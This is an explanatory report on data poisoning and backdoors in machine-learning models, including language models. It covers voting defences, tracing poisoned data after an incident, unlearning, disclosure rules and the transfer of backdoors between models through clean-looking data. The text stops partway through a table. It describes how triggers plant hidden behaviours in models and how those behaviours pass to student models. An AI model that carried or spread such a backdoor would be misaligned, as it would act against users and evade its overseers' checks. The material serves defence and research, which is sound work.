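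The agencies recommend copying articles in random order and allowing time for review, and both would help. The researchers estimate that copying in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a badly timed edit. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would stop a subtle edit that moderators didn't recognise as vandalism.

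Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them.

### Voting by source

Source labels can still limit the damage when a company fails to detect poisoned data. The basic technique is the voting defence from the NIST taxonomy, which trains each model on its own partition of the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents an influential version.

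Suppose the spam company has 50 models, and 40 call a message spam while 10 don't. Each poisoned partition can move at most one vote from one side to the other. With 14 poisoned partitions, the vote could become 26 to 24, and the message would still go to the spam folder. A fifteenth could make it 25 to 25. In general, the number of poisoned partitions that a decision is certain to survive is:

r = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

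Here a is the number of votes for the winner, b is the number for the runner-up, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. For a vote of 40 to 10 with t = 1, r is 14. The guarantee is that poison can't change the decision, which may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a partition by hashing it. This spreads a source's examples across the partitions, so a forum member with 250 poisoned messages could reach nearly every model. The company could hash the name of the source instead. All of that member's messages would then go to one partition and could change only one model's vote, whether there were 250 or 2,000.

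Researchers have used the same idea in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without handing over their data. *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes a method that hashes each participant's identifier to choose a group, trains one model per group and takes a vote among the models. One malicious participant can then affect at most one group. This is the closest published match to what the spam company would do, though the company would pool data it already holds.

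The choice of what counts as a source matters a great deal. Suppose the company's 100,000 messages came from 1,000 equally active accounts, with 20 accounts in each partition. *FLCert* (2022), another study of voting in federated learning, gives a formula for the share of random groups that contain at least one malicious participant:

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from n, and m is the number of malicious accounts. If 16 of 1,000 accounts were malicious, about 14 of the 50 partitions (28%) would contain at least one. If 100 were malicious, about 88% of the partitions would, and the vote would offer almost no protection. An attacker who could predict the partition for each new account would need only 15 well-chosen accounts to threaten a 40 to 10 vote.

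The company could avoid counting accounts by keeping its three batches in separate partitions. With about 2,000 messages in each partition, the forum would fill five partitions, the vendor 15 and the company's own mail 30. If the vote were 40 to 10, the majority would hold even if every forum message were poisoned. If the vendor had poisoned all its messages, however, 15 changed votes could produce a tie. Another drawback is that a model trained only on forum mail may classify other mail poorly.

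Voting helps with backdoors, which the test of leaving out a source can't detect, and it doesn't require anyone to know the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers inputs containing a trigger, as long as the trigger has no effect on models without poisoned training data. If one partition contains the forum member's odd reference number, the model trained on that partition will respond to it, but the other 49 models can outvote that one.

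### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from far fewer examples, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the photographs in CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of added or deleted training examples that at least half of the test images were certain to withstand:

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
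|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so thousands of partitions still work. For photographs and traffic signs, more partitions made the models so weak that they agreed less often, and the protection shrank. Spam is probably somewhere in between, but the company would have to test this on its own mail. If the filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, ordinary mistakes would harm customers far more than a rare attack would.

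The method loses less accuracy when the attacker can change only labels. In a version for this case, each model learns from all the examples without their labels, and then from the labels in its own partition. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 70.2% to 90.9%. With 1,000 partitions, accuracy was still 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 false labels among 50,000. This version would suit the case of the vendor's dishonest reader, who doesn't write the messages, but not the case of spammers, who do.

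*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the earlier guarantees a little by cutting the data into smaller pieces and using each piece in several models. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate decision needs at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If that is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible result. For a spam filter that needs 2,000 messages to work well, a training set of 100,000 messages would protect against only a few dozen poisoned ones.

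Grouping by source changes what the company has to count. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024), a theoretical study of how a model's size affects its vulnerability, recommends keeping each source's data in a separate "sandbox" instead of a common pool. For H honest sources with N examples each and P poisoning sources, its analysis suggests that a model becomes vulnerable when its number of parameters reaches roughly:

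N × (H / P)²

The estimate leaves out constants and slowly changing factors, so it can't give the company an exact limit. But it suggests that honest sources offer more protection when each supplies more data, and that doubling the number of poisoning sources cuts the safe size of the model to a quarter. Both this estimate and the vote depend on true source labels, which signatures and attestations can help protect. If poisoned data still causes an incident, investigators can combine these labels with the traceback methods in *Poison Forensics* (2021) to find out who supplied it.

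## Once a model misbehaves, can the harmful data be found?

Suppose a customer of the email service complains in March that the filter delivered a fraudulent invoice from an invented haulage company. The email service's investigators can use lineage records to list everything that could have affected the classifier, and training data attribution to estimate which of the listed training messages actually affected how it classified the invoice.

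If the company has kept good records, a backward lineage query on that week's classifier returns exactly the 100,000 messages it learned from. If the company trains each classifier from scratch, it can set aside the rest of the past year's messages, of which it may have stored five million in total. If it starts each week from the previous classifier, the query also returns the earlier weeks' messages. The investigators can then run the invoice through the older classifiers. If the version from the second week of February blocked it and the next version delivered it, the messages added between them are the best place to start.

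Attribution takes far more computing per message, so a shorter list saves a lot of work. It produces a ranked list of suspicious messages but doesn't identify anyone, so the company then returns to the lineage record. If 230 of the top 250 messages have the same vendor employee's name in their labelling records, the company knows whom to ask.

### Working backward from one error

The best-known method for finding the harmful data is *Poison Forensics*, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented at a security conference in 2022. Investigators need the model, all its training data, the input that caused the error and the wrong answer it produced. They don't need to know the type of attack.

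The method works by elimination. For each training example, a program estimates how the model's final layer would differ if the model had learned nothing from that example. Poisoned examples that teach the same behaviour tend to produce similar estimates, even if they don't look alike. A clustering algorithm uses these estimates to split the training data into two groups.

The program then makes the model "forget" one group and checks whether the error gets weaker. Retraining without the group would be slow, so the program briefly trains the existing model to give every possible answer equal probability on that group's examples, while keeping its usual answers on the rest. It discards the group as innocent if:

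ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

Here x is the invoice, y is the wrong answer ("not spam"), F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after forgetting. The loss, ℓ, is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer. The program therefore discards a group as innocent if the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer after forgetting that group. It then splits the remaining data again and repeats the test until it can't discard anything more. The remaining data is the suspected poison.

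In a test with BadNets, a backdoor attack that puts a small patch on images, the average loss was initially 0.09, or about 91% confidence in the wrong answer. The loss fell to 0.02, or about 98% confidence, after the model unlearned a clean group of data. It rose to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence, after the model unlearned the poisoned group, a difference large enough to tell the two groups apart easily.

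Shan and colleagues also prove that, in simplified cases, discarding a group that passes the test never lowers the share of poison in the remaining data. The proof for ordinary training methods assumes the loss is bowl-shaped. Deep neural networks don't satisfy that assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

They ran the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 separate errors for each:

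| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace portraits | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | Portraits with glasses as the trigger | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet photographs | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
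| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet photographs | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER malware records | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The first four rows show attacks with falsified labels. The other five show clean-label attacks, which were harder to trace because the poisoned examples resembled the ordinary ones more closely. On CIFAR-10, the program needed about three rounds of splitting for BadNets and nearly 11 for Bullseye Polytope.

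The examples the method missed appear to have done little harm. When the team removed the poisoned portraits the method missed and repeated the physical attack, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned portraits at random lowered it by 1.02%.

High precision matters because someone may lose a contract or a job over the result. At 98.4% precision, about 24 of every 1,500 flagged messages would be wrongly flagged. If those 24 were scattered among the vendor's other readers, each would have one or two, and nobody would mistake any of those readers for the culprit.

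Detectors designed to find poison before an attack did much worse when tested after one. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger without an observed error to work from, had 98.7% precision against BadNets on CIFAR-10 but found no poison in the glasses and malware attacks.

These results are four years old and come from image and malware classifiers. In the three image attacks with false labels, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, a far larger share than in the language-model experiments with 250 documents. The spam company would have to test the method on its own classifier, perhaps by planting a harmless backdoor and seeing whether investigators could trace it.

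Later researchers have adapted traceback to models that several parties train together without pooling their data. *UTrace* (2024) covers private collaborative learning. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), Jia, Fang and colleagues look for the participants behind an error. They found that defences during training often had limited effect when participants' data differed greatly or many participants were malicious, which makes investigating afterwards more valuable.

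### Attempts to evade the investigation

Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers would learn about the method and try to defeat it. They gave their simulated attackers complete knowledge of the training process and the tracing program.

One way attackers tried to evade tracing was to make the poison resemble ordinary data. In the Trojan attack on face recognition, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tracing method's precision stayed at 95.9% and its recall at 96.7%. The attack stopped working when the resemblance was any closer. The attackers also added harmless "helper" images to fill the gap between poisoned and ordinary data. With 10,000 of them, the attack worked 21% of the time and tracing precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. This is more than the 4% maximum drop that Shan and colleagues claim in their overview, though the method still found nearly all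 the poison.

The attack still worked at least 97% of the time when the attackers divided the poison into two dissimilar groups, but dividing it didn't help them much. The poisoned images shared a trigger and a purpose, so they stayed fairly close together however hard the attackers tried to separate them. When the attackers poisoned half of all the training data, precision remained above 95% and recall above 92%.

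A more worrying possibility is a false flag, in which someone designs an input so that the program traces the error to an innocent supplier. For example, a rival that wants the labelling vendor to lose its contract could try to construct an email that the filter misclassifies and the program traces to the vendor's messages. Shan and colleagues didn't test this. They recommend that a person confirm any finding before anyone acts on it, and note that a finding is no more reliable than the provenance records behind it.

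Investigators also have to establish whether poisoned data caused the error. A spammer may have evaded an unpoisoned filter, or the filter may have made an ordinary mistake. Shan and colleagues expect such errors to change when the model forgets either half of its training data, whereas an error caused by poisoning should persist when clean data is removed. On each dataset, they tested 100 examples of each of four evasion attacks and 100 ordinary errors, and the program classified none of them as poisoning.

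### Influence functions

An influence function scores each training example separately. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Training tries to find the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all n examples. Suppose the company gave one message, z, slightly more weight than the others and trained again. The influence of z on a test case, t, is the rate at which the loss on t would change as that extra weight increased from zero:

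I(z, t) = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of numbers showing how quickly that loss changes as each parameter changes, and gₜ is the gradient for the test case t. H, the Hessian, is a table of numbers describing the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying its inverse by g_z and negating the result estimates how much each parameter would change if z had more weight. Multiplying that by gₜ estimates the resulting change in the loss on t.

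In a model with a single parameter, all three would be ordinary numbers. If gₜ is 2, H is 4 and g_z is 3, the influence is −(2 × 3)/4, or −1.5. If the investigators measure the loss for the wrong answer, "not spam", a negative influence means that giving z more weight would make that answer more likely, so z is a suspect. Removing z reduces its weight by 1/n, so with 100,000 messages the loss should rise by about 0.000015.

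A change that small is hard to distinguish from an error in the estimate. The formula also treats the effect of each message as linear, while a backdoor may depend on a threshold. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. Removing any one of the 250 might change almost nothing, although removing 150 could stop the attack. Shan and colleagues therefore test groups of training examples. When they used influence functions to trace BadNets on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

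The calculation needs much more computing power and memory for large language models. For a model with seven billion parameters, each gradient has seven billion numbers and takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The gradients for 5,000 training examples would fill 70 terabytes. The Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so programs have to approximate its effect instead of computing it in full.

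The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function. A large network's loss has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, cite several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. They add that the effect of one example is spread over billions of parameters, where noise easily hides it.

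### Attribution in language models

Li and colleagues tested attribution on planted poison in three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They mixed a small set of poisoned examples, about 5% of the data, into ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned each model on the mixture. The backdoor then worked more than 99% of the time. Each attribution method had to rank the training examples by their influence on the bad answers. These are the shares of the top 100 examples that really were poisoned:

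| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| LESS | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| RepT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing examples at random would have given about 5%, so influence functions were useless here. LESS, which reduces the computation by using the small set of parameters that LoRA trains, was barely better. Both methods did better when the poisoned examples were openly harmful answers with no trigger, with LESS reaching 42% to 56% and influence functions 6% to 23%.

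Li and colleagues propose RepT, a method that uses the model's internal signals as it processes text, rather than its parameters. For each example, RepT records the signals at the end of the prompt and the direction in which they would have to change for the model to start producing the answer. It combines these into a list of numbers called a signature, then ranks training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the bad answer. The same calculation can highlight the words that mattered most in a training example, which could lead an investigator to the trigger.

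RepT's results are impressive, but the test may have suited the method. RepT looks for examples with similar signatures, and a backdoor made from many examples with the same trigger and the same kind of answer produces them. An example can resemble a bad answer without having caused it, so RepT could flag harmless examples, and it could miss harmful ones that don't resemble the answer they caused. Poison like that of Draganov and colleagues, in which ordinary answers carry a hidden preference, would be a harder test. The models had also learned the poison during fine-tuning on a modest dataset, so the results don't show that anyone could find 250 documents among the billions used in pretraining.

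*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a more demanding set-up. The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which 4,000 were clean, 500 were harmful, and 500 contained the trigger but were benign. The harmful examples combined the trigger with a particular context and a wrong answer. Searching for the trigger alone would return 1,000 examples, half of them benign. Similarly, the haulage company's odd reference number might also appear in genuine delivery notices.

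A high influence score can also be a poor guide to what removing the data will do. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies of language models found that influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting examples. The paper also describes an attack, Infusion, that uses influence functions to choose which training examples to alter. The attack reliably changed the behaviour of image models but had much less effect on language models, especially after longer training. Weak influence estimates for language models therefore hinder attackers as well as investigators.

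Different methods can also give conflicting answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. If the spam company and its vendor disagreed about who had caused the incident, each could commission an analysis using the method that favored its side. They should agree on the method before either sees the results.

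The best way to settle such a dispute is to retrain without the suspected messages, much as in the source-removal tests before release. The investigators now have the advantage of knowing which input exposes the problem. They should train several models without the suspected messages, using different random seeds, and several more without an equal number of randomly chosen messages. If the invoice gets past every model except those trained without the suspected messages, the company has strong evidence that those messages caused the error. Like the earlier tests, this is too expensive for large language models.

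### Matching text is not evidence of cause

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models and searches the training data for long passages that also appear word for word in the answer. The training data is huge, but the search takes only seconds because it uses a prebuilt index. OLMoTrace doesn't measure how any document affected the model.

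Suppose a chatbot writes, "Payment is due within thirty days of the invoice date." A text search might find that sentence in thousands of training documents. The model would probably have written it even if any one of those documents had been removed, and it might have produced it from similar wording even if no document contained that exact sentence.

Poisoned documents can also affect an answer without sharing any words with it. The gibberish that a backdoored model produces after its trigger may match nothing in the training data, and a document that teaches a bias may never mention its target. So a search with no matches doesn't show that a document is harmless. Text matching is still useful because it takes little compute to find suspect documents this way, especially when a model repeats an unusual false claim. Investigators can then test whether those documents caused the behavior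 by removing them.

### Removing the data and retraining

While the investigation continues, the company can limit the damage by restoring a classifier from before the suspected messages arrived. A forward query then finds every other affected model, and the company can remove the messages and any altered copies before the next training run.

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data is the most dependable repair, but only if the company has found enough of that data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) emphasises that any poison left in the training data can plant the backdoor again. With a privacy request, by contrast, the company knows exactly whose data to remove.

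Suppose the investigators find 200 of a dishonest reader's 250 false labels. Removing all 1,500 messages he labelled is safest, because it also removes the 50 false labels they missed, and the 1,250 correctly labelled messages are a small loss to a training set of 100,000. They could also send the messages to another reader for new labels.

If the company has been starting each week's classifier from the previous one, it has to go back to the last version from before the attack and redo every weekly training run since. If an employee began the attack in January, that could mean ten runs. A developer of language models might have to repeat months of work on thousands of processors.

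Sharded training can reduce the computing needed for retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes it as a way to handle requests to delete personal data. As in the voting defence, the developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. When someone asks for an example to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 50 equal shards, that takes about 2% of the computing needed to retrain them all. The developer can also feed each shard to its model in stages and save a copy after each stage, so that retraining can start from the last copy saved before the model used the unwanted example.

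The saving shrinks quickly if the unwanted examples are scattered. With 50 shards and random placement, the average number that contain at least one of k bad examples is about:

50 × (1 − 0.98ᵏ)

Ten bad messages affect about nine of the 50 shards, but 250 affect nearly all of them, so sharding saves almost no retraining. If a company already assigns messages to shards by source for voting, it needs to retrain only the one model that learned from the dishonest reader's messages.

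### Does unlearning remove poison?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of certain examples from a finished model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as equivalent to a model retrained from scratch without those examples. The forgetting step in *Poison Forensics* is a rough form of unlearning. It only has to show whether an error weakens, so it doesn't need to meet the higher standard required for a model that customers will use.

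The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too freely, reports on 2025 experiments in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods only poisoned examples to remove. This is the easiest possible case because it assumes that investigators made no mistakes in choosing the examples. The methods still often failed to remove the bad behaviour across several kinds of attack and model.

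A language model may no longer repeat a poisoned document but still respond to the trigger it learned from that document. A company that checked only whether the model could recite the deleted text would then wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. The company should test the model on the inputs that caused the incident and on new inputs containing the same trigger.

*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, again with the poison already identified. Their effectiveness varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method, PGU, kept the classifier accurate when removing 2,500 falsely labelled images but not when removing 5,000. Of the methods tested against false labels, ℓ₁-sparsity had the best balance of accuracy and removal.

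Schoepf and Foster try to remove a trigger when only some of the poisoned data has been identified. Unlearning with their method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. For the spam company, even a 1.41% loss would mean more legitimate email in the spam folder, and retraining a small classifier would usually be better.

*BackFlush* (2026) makes the strongest claim of success. It reports that planting additional data in language models and then removing it also removed backdoors that were already there. Attacks reportedly worked only about 1% of the time afterwards, while accuracy on normal inputs was about 99%. The method doesn't require knowing the original trigger, which would be a great help if no one could find the poisoned data. But the developers tested their own method, and the earlier failures are a good reason to wait for independent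 tests. Even a 1% success rate could be too high if an attacker can send the same fraudulent invoice to 10,000 people.

### NIST's plans for incident response

NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents and wasn't written with poisoned training data in mind. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on handling incidents involving AI. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published, one speaker wrote that responders should have an inventory of models and training data before an incident happens.

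In autumn 2026, NIST published IR 8621, a report on the May workshop. NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, and the update may have two parts, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended harm. Related guidance would include incidents involving training and testing data. The two parts resemble the workstreams in *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides for the workshop.

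The plan most relevant to lineage concerns SP 800-92, NIST's guide to managing logs, which NIST may update or supplement with material on events in a model's life, provenance and forensic evidence. The spam company would benefit from guidance on how long to keep each week's training set, classifier and gate results, and how to show that nobody had changed them. NIST hasn't set deadlines for any of this work or promised that the log guidance will cover these details.

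Investigators may also have trouble reproducing an error, because some AI systems give different answers under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems that workshop participants raised. Saving the exact input, the model version and any random settings when the error occurs helps, since *Poison Forensics* and RepT both start from a specific bad answer. But participants also warned that saved prompts and outputs may contain sensitive information. Even if the fraudulent invoice might be harmless to keep, the customer's reply could include her bank details.

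Poisoning also makes incidents harder to classify. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed by the attacker, so the backdoor doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. If an agent at the spam company began forwarding customers' mail to a stranger, the company's engineers might have to check the training data for a backdoor before they could classify the incident.

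Investigators might not have the data. Workshop participants noted that model providers, cloud companies and other vendors often control the technical records an investigator needs. They recommended contracts that give customers audit rights, notice of incidents and access to evidence.

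## What if the data or the model comes from someone else?

Missing records are an even bigger problem when a vendor supplied the model itself. Suppose the spam company replaces its classifier with an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it every week on its 100,000 messages. The lineage records still cover all those messages, but a backward query from this week's classifier now also leads to a downloaded file that can't be traced any further. The developer may have trained that model on trillions of words that the company has never seen.

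The company can record the file's hash, version, source and download date. If the developer later announces that one version contained a backdoor, a forward query will find every classifier built on it. But if the filter starts delivering fraudulent invoices and nothing in the company's own messages explains it, the company can't search the developer's training data or retrain the model with some of that data removed. Only the developer can do that, though the company can identify the gap through its policies under GOVERN 6.1 and risk mapping under MAP 4.1.

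### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on how much they publish about their models. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern data, such as whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data and the methods it uses to process the data it collects.

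The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average fell partly because the researchers made the test harder by changing the indicators and raising the standard for several of them. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the project's findings, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before.

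A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their weights. The spam company could download Alibaba's Qwen model and inspect every number in it without learning which websites it was trained on. Developers that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points on average as the rest on the indicators for data, computing and other inputs, so a buyer who cares about lineage has some choice.

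### The EU's training-data summaries

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* explains that the duty applies to developers of any model offered in the EU, wherever they trained it, but not to companies that merely use the model. Developers have until 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the EU market when the duty began.

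Developers summarize their training data by filling in a template from the European Commission. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the template as a minimal baseline that requires less detail about licensed data. A completed summary gives a broad range for the amount of each type of data, the date collection stopped, and yes-or-no answers about categories of sources, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that compiles the summaries.

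Many developers were slow to comply. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. The paper graded five summaries from other developers. Only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed, and the one for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, received top marks throughout.

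On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. By then, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and believed 20 more models should have had one. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Later that month, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now counts 80 summaries, but still finds many of them vague, incomplete or hard to locate.

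Even a perfect summary would be a poor lineage record. The spam company might learn from it that a developer crawled the web until June 2025 and used synthetic data, meaning data that another model generated. That could help the company compare suppliers, but it wouldn't help the company find 250 poisoned documents or learn whether the developer had used a particular website.

### The arguments for disclosure and confidentiality

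Blankvoort and colleagues argue that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking developers' conduct. Copyright holders can't tell whether a developer respected their wishes, and privacy regulators can't tell whether a model learned from sensitive data. They add that if small open-source teams can publish good summaries, wealthy companies can too. Buyers also have reason to want disclosure because they may be liable to their own customers for a fault caused by someone else's data.

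Developers have some good reasons to keep data confidential. A carefully chosen dataset is valuable, and competitors could copy how it was put together. Spoczynski and colleagues note that datasets may also contain personal information that developers must legally protect. A detailed list of websites and collection dates could help attackers decide which expired domains to buy.

Other reasons are less persuasive. Disclosure can expose a developer to expensive lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic reached in a copyright case. This risk explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it to the people whose work the developer used. Companies also cite technical complexity and say they can't trace every source, according to *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*, an article on the French technology site Génération-NT. This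 is a weak objection to a template that mostly requires broad categories. It would also worry a buyer, because a developer that can't trace its sources would struggle to remove a poisoned one.

A developer that doesn't want to publish its records could still let an auditor inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, or use attestations and zero-knowledge proofs to establish particular facts. The spam company doesn't need a copy of the training data, but it would gain a lot from knowing which checks the developer ran and being able to ask whether the data included a suspect source.

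### Rebuilding lineage for public datasets

A company can read every example in a public dataset but may find little information about where the examples came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that audits public datasets, found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections. Akgül and colleagues cite its work as evidence that missing or ambiguous records make it harder to comply with the law and to reproduce results.

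This limits what anyone can reconstruct later. Suppose the spam company has trained on a public collection of emails since 2022 and is only now documenting it. The download page lists a licence and describes the emails as "donated by users". If that licence is wrong, an engineer may still copy it into the lineage record, where it will look as reliable as everything else. This makes a wrong licence more dangerous than a blank field, which would show the company that something was missing.

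A hash computed today can show whether the file changes from now on, but it can't show that this is the file the company used in 2022 unless someone kept a copy or an earlier hash. The company should mark each entry in the record as either recorded at the time or reconstructed, and note the evidence for it. Akgül and colleagues mention attempts to infer missing provenance with language models, but warn that a model may invent an answer. The company could use a model's guesses to decide where to look, but shouldn't record them as facts.

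### Bills of materials and signed models

A bill of materials for an AI system might name the model's version and developer, the datasets and earlier models it was built from, the software it depends on, and the licences for each. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX are standard formats for such lists, and both can describe models and datasets as well as software. If someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, a company with good lists can quickly search for every product that used it.

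Using a bill of materials to track a model's components is still new in AI. In 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues wrote that they knew of no framework that did this besides their own, Atlas.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a project for signing model files, so that companies can check downloaded models as they would signed datasets. Spoczynski and colleagues consider this crucial but note that it can't establish lineage without other tools.

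A signature on a list of training datasets doesn't prove that the list is complete. If a developer trained on 13 datasets and listed 12, the signature would be valid, all 12 hashes would match, and the buyer would have no hash for the missing one. To detect the omission, the buyer would need evidence about the training run itself, such as an attestation from the hardware or a zero-knowledge proof of training.

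### Traits that pass through clean data

Even a complete list of datasets can omit something important. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from data that has no apparent connection with those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the original experiment. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal. When they asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", it often named the teacher's animal. In one Qwen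 test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

A validation gate would find nothing wrong with this data, and neither would a human reader, because each example is a correctly formatted list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that if the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, which can change its answers on other subjects.

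A student model can also inherit a backdoor, which, unlike a preference for wolves, might be harmful. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names.

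In that test, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which an ordinary text file doesn't contain. The researchers also report transferring the backdoor through text alone, but with 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. An attacker who can supply only text may therefore need far more data.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the wolf student with Qwen's standard system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. When they tested it with no system prompt, only 12.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, and they concluded that LoRA causes it. That conclusion now looks too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in a small model after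 training all its weights.

### Does the student need the same base model?

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed between models that started from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

Tang and colleagues found that a shared base model makes a large difference but isn't strictly necessary. They ran thousands of tests on small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each pairing, they counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

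| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
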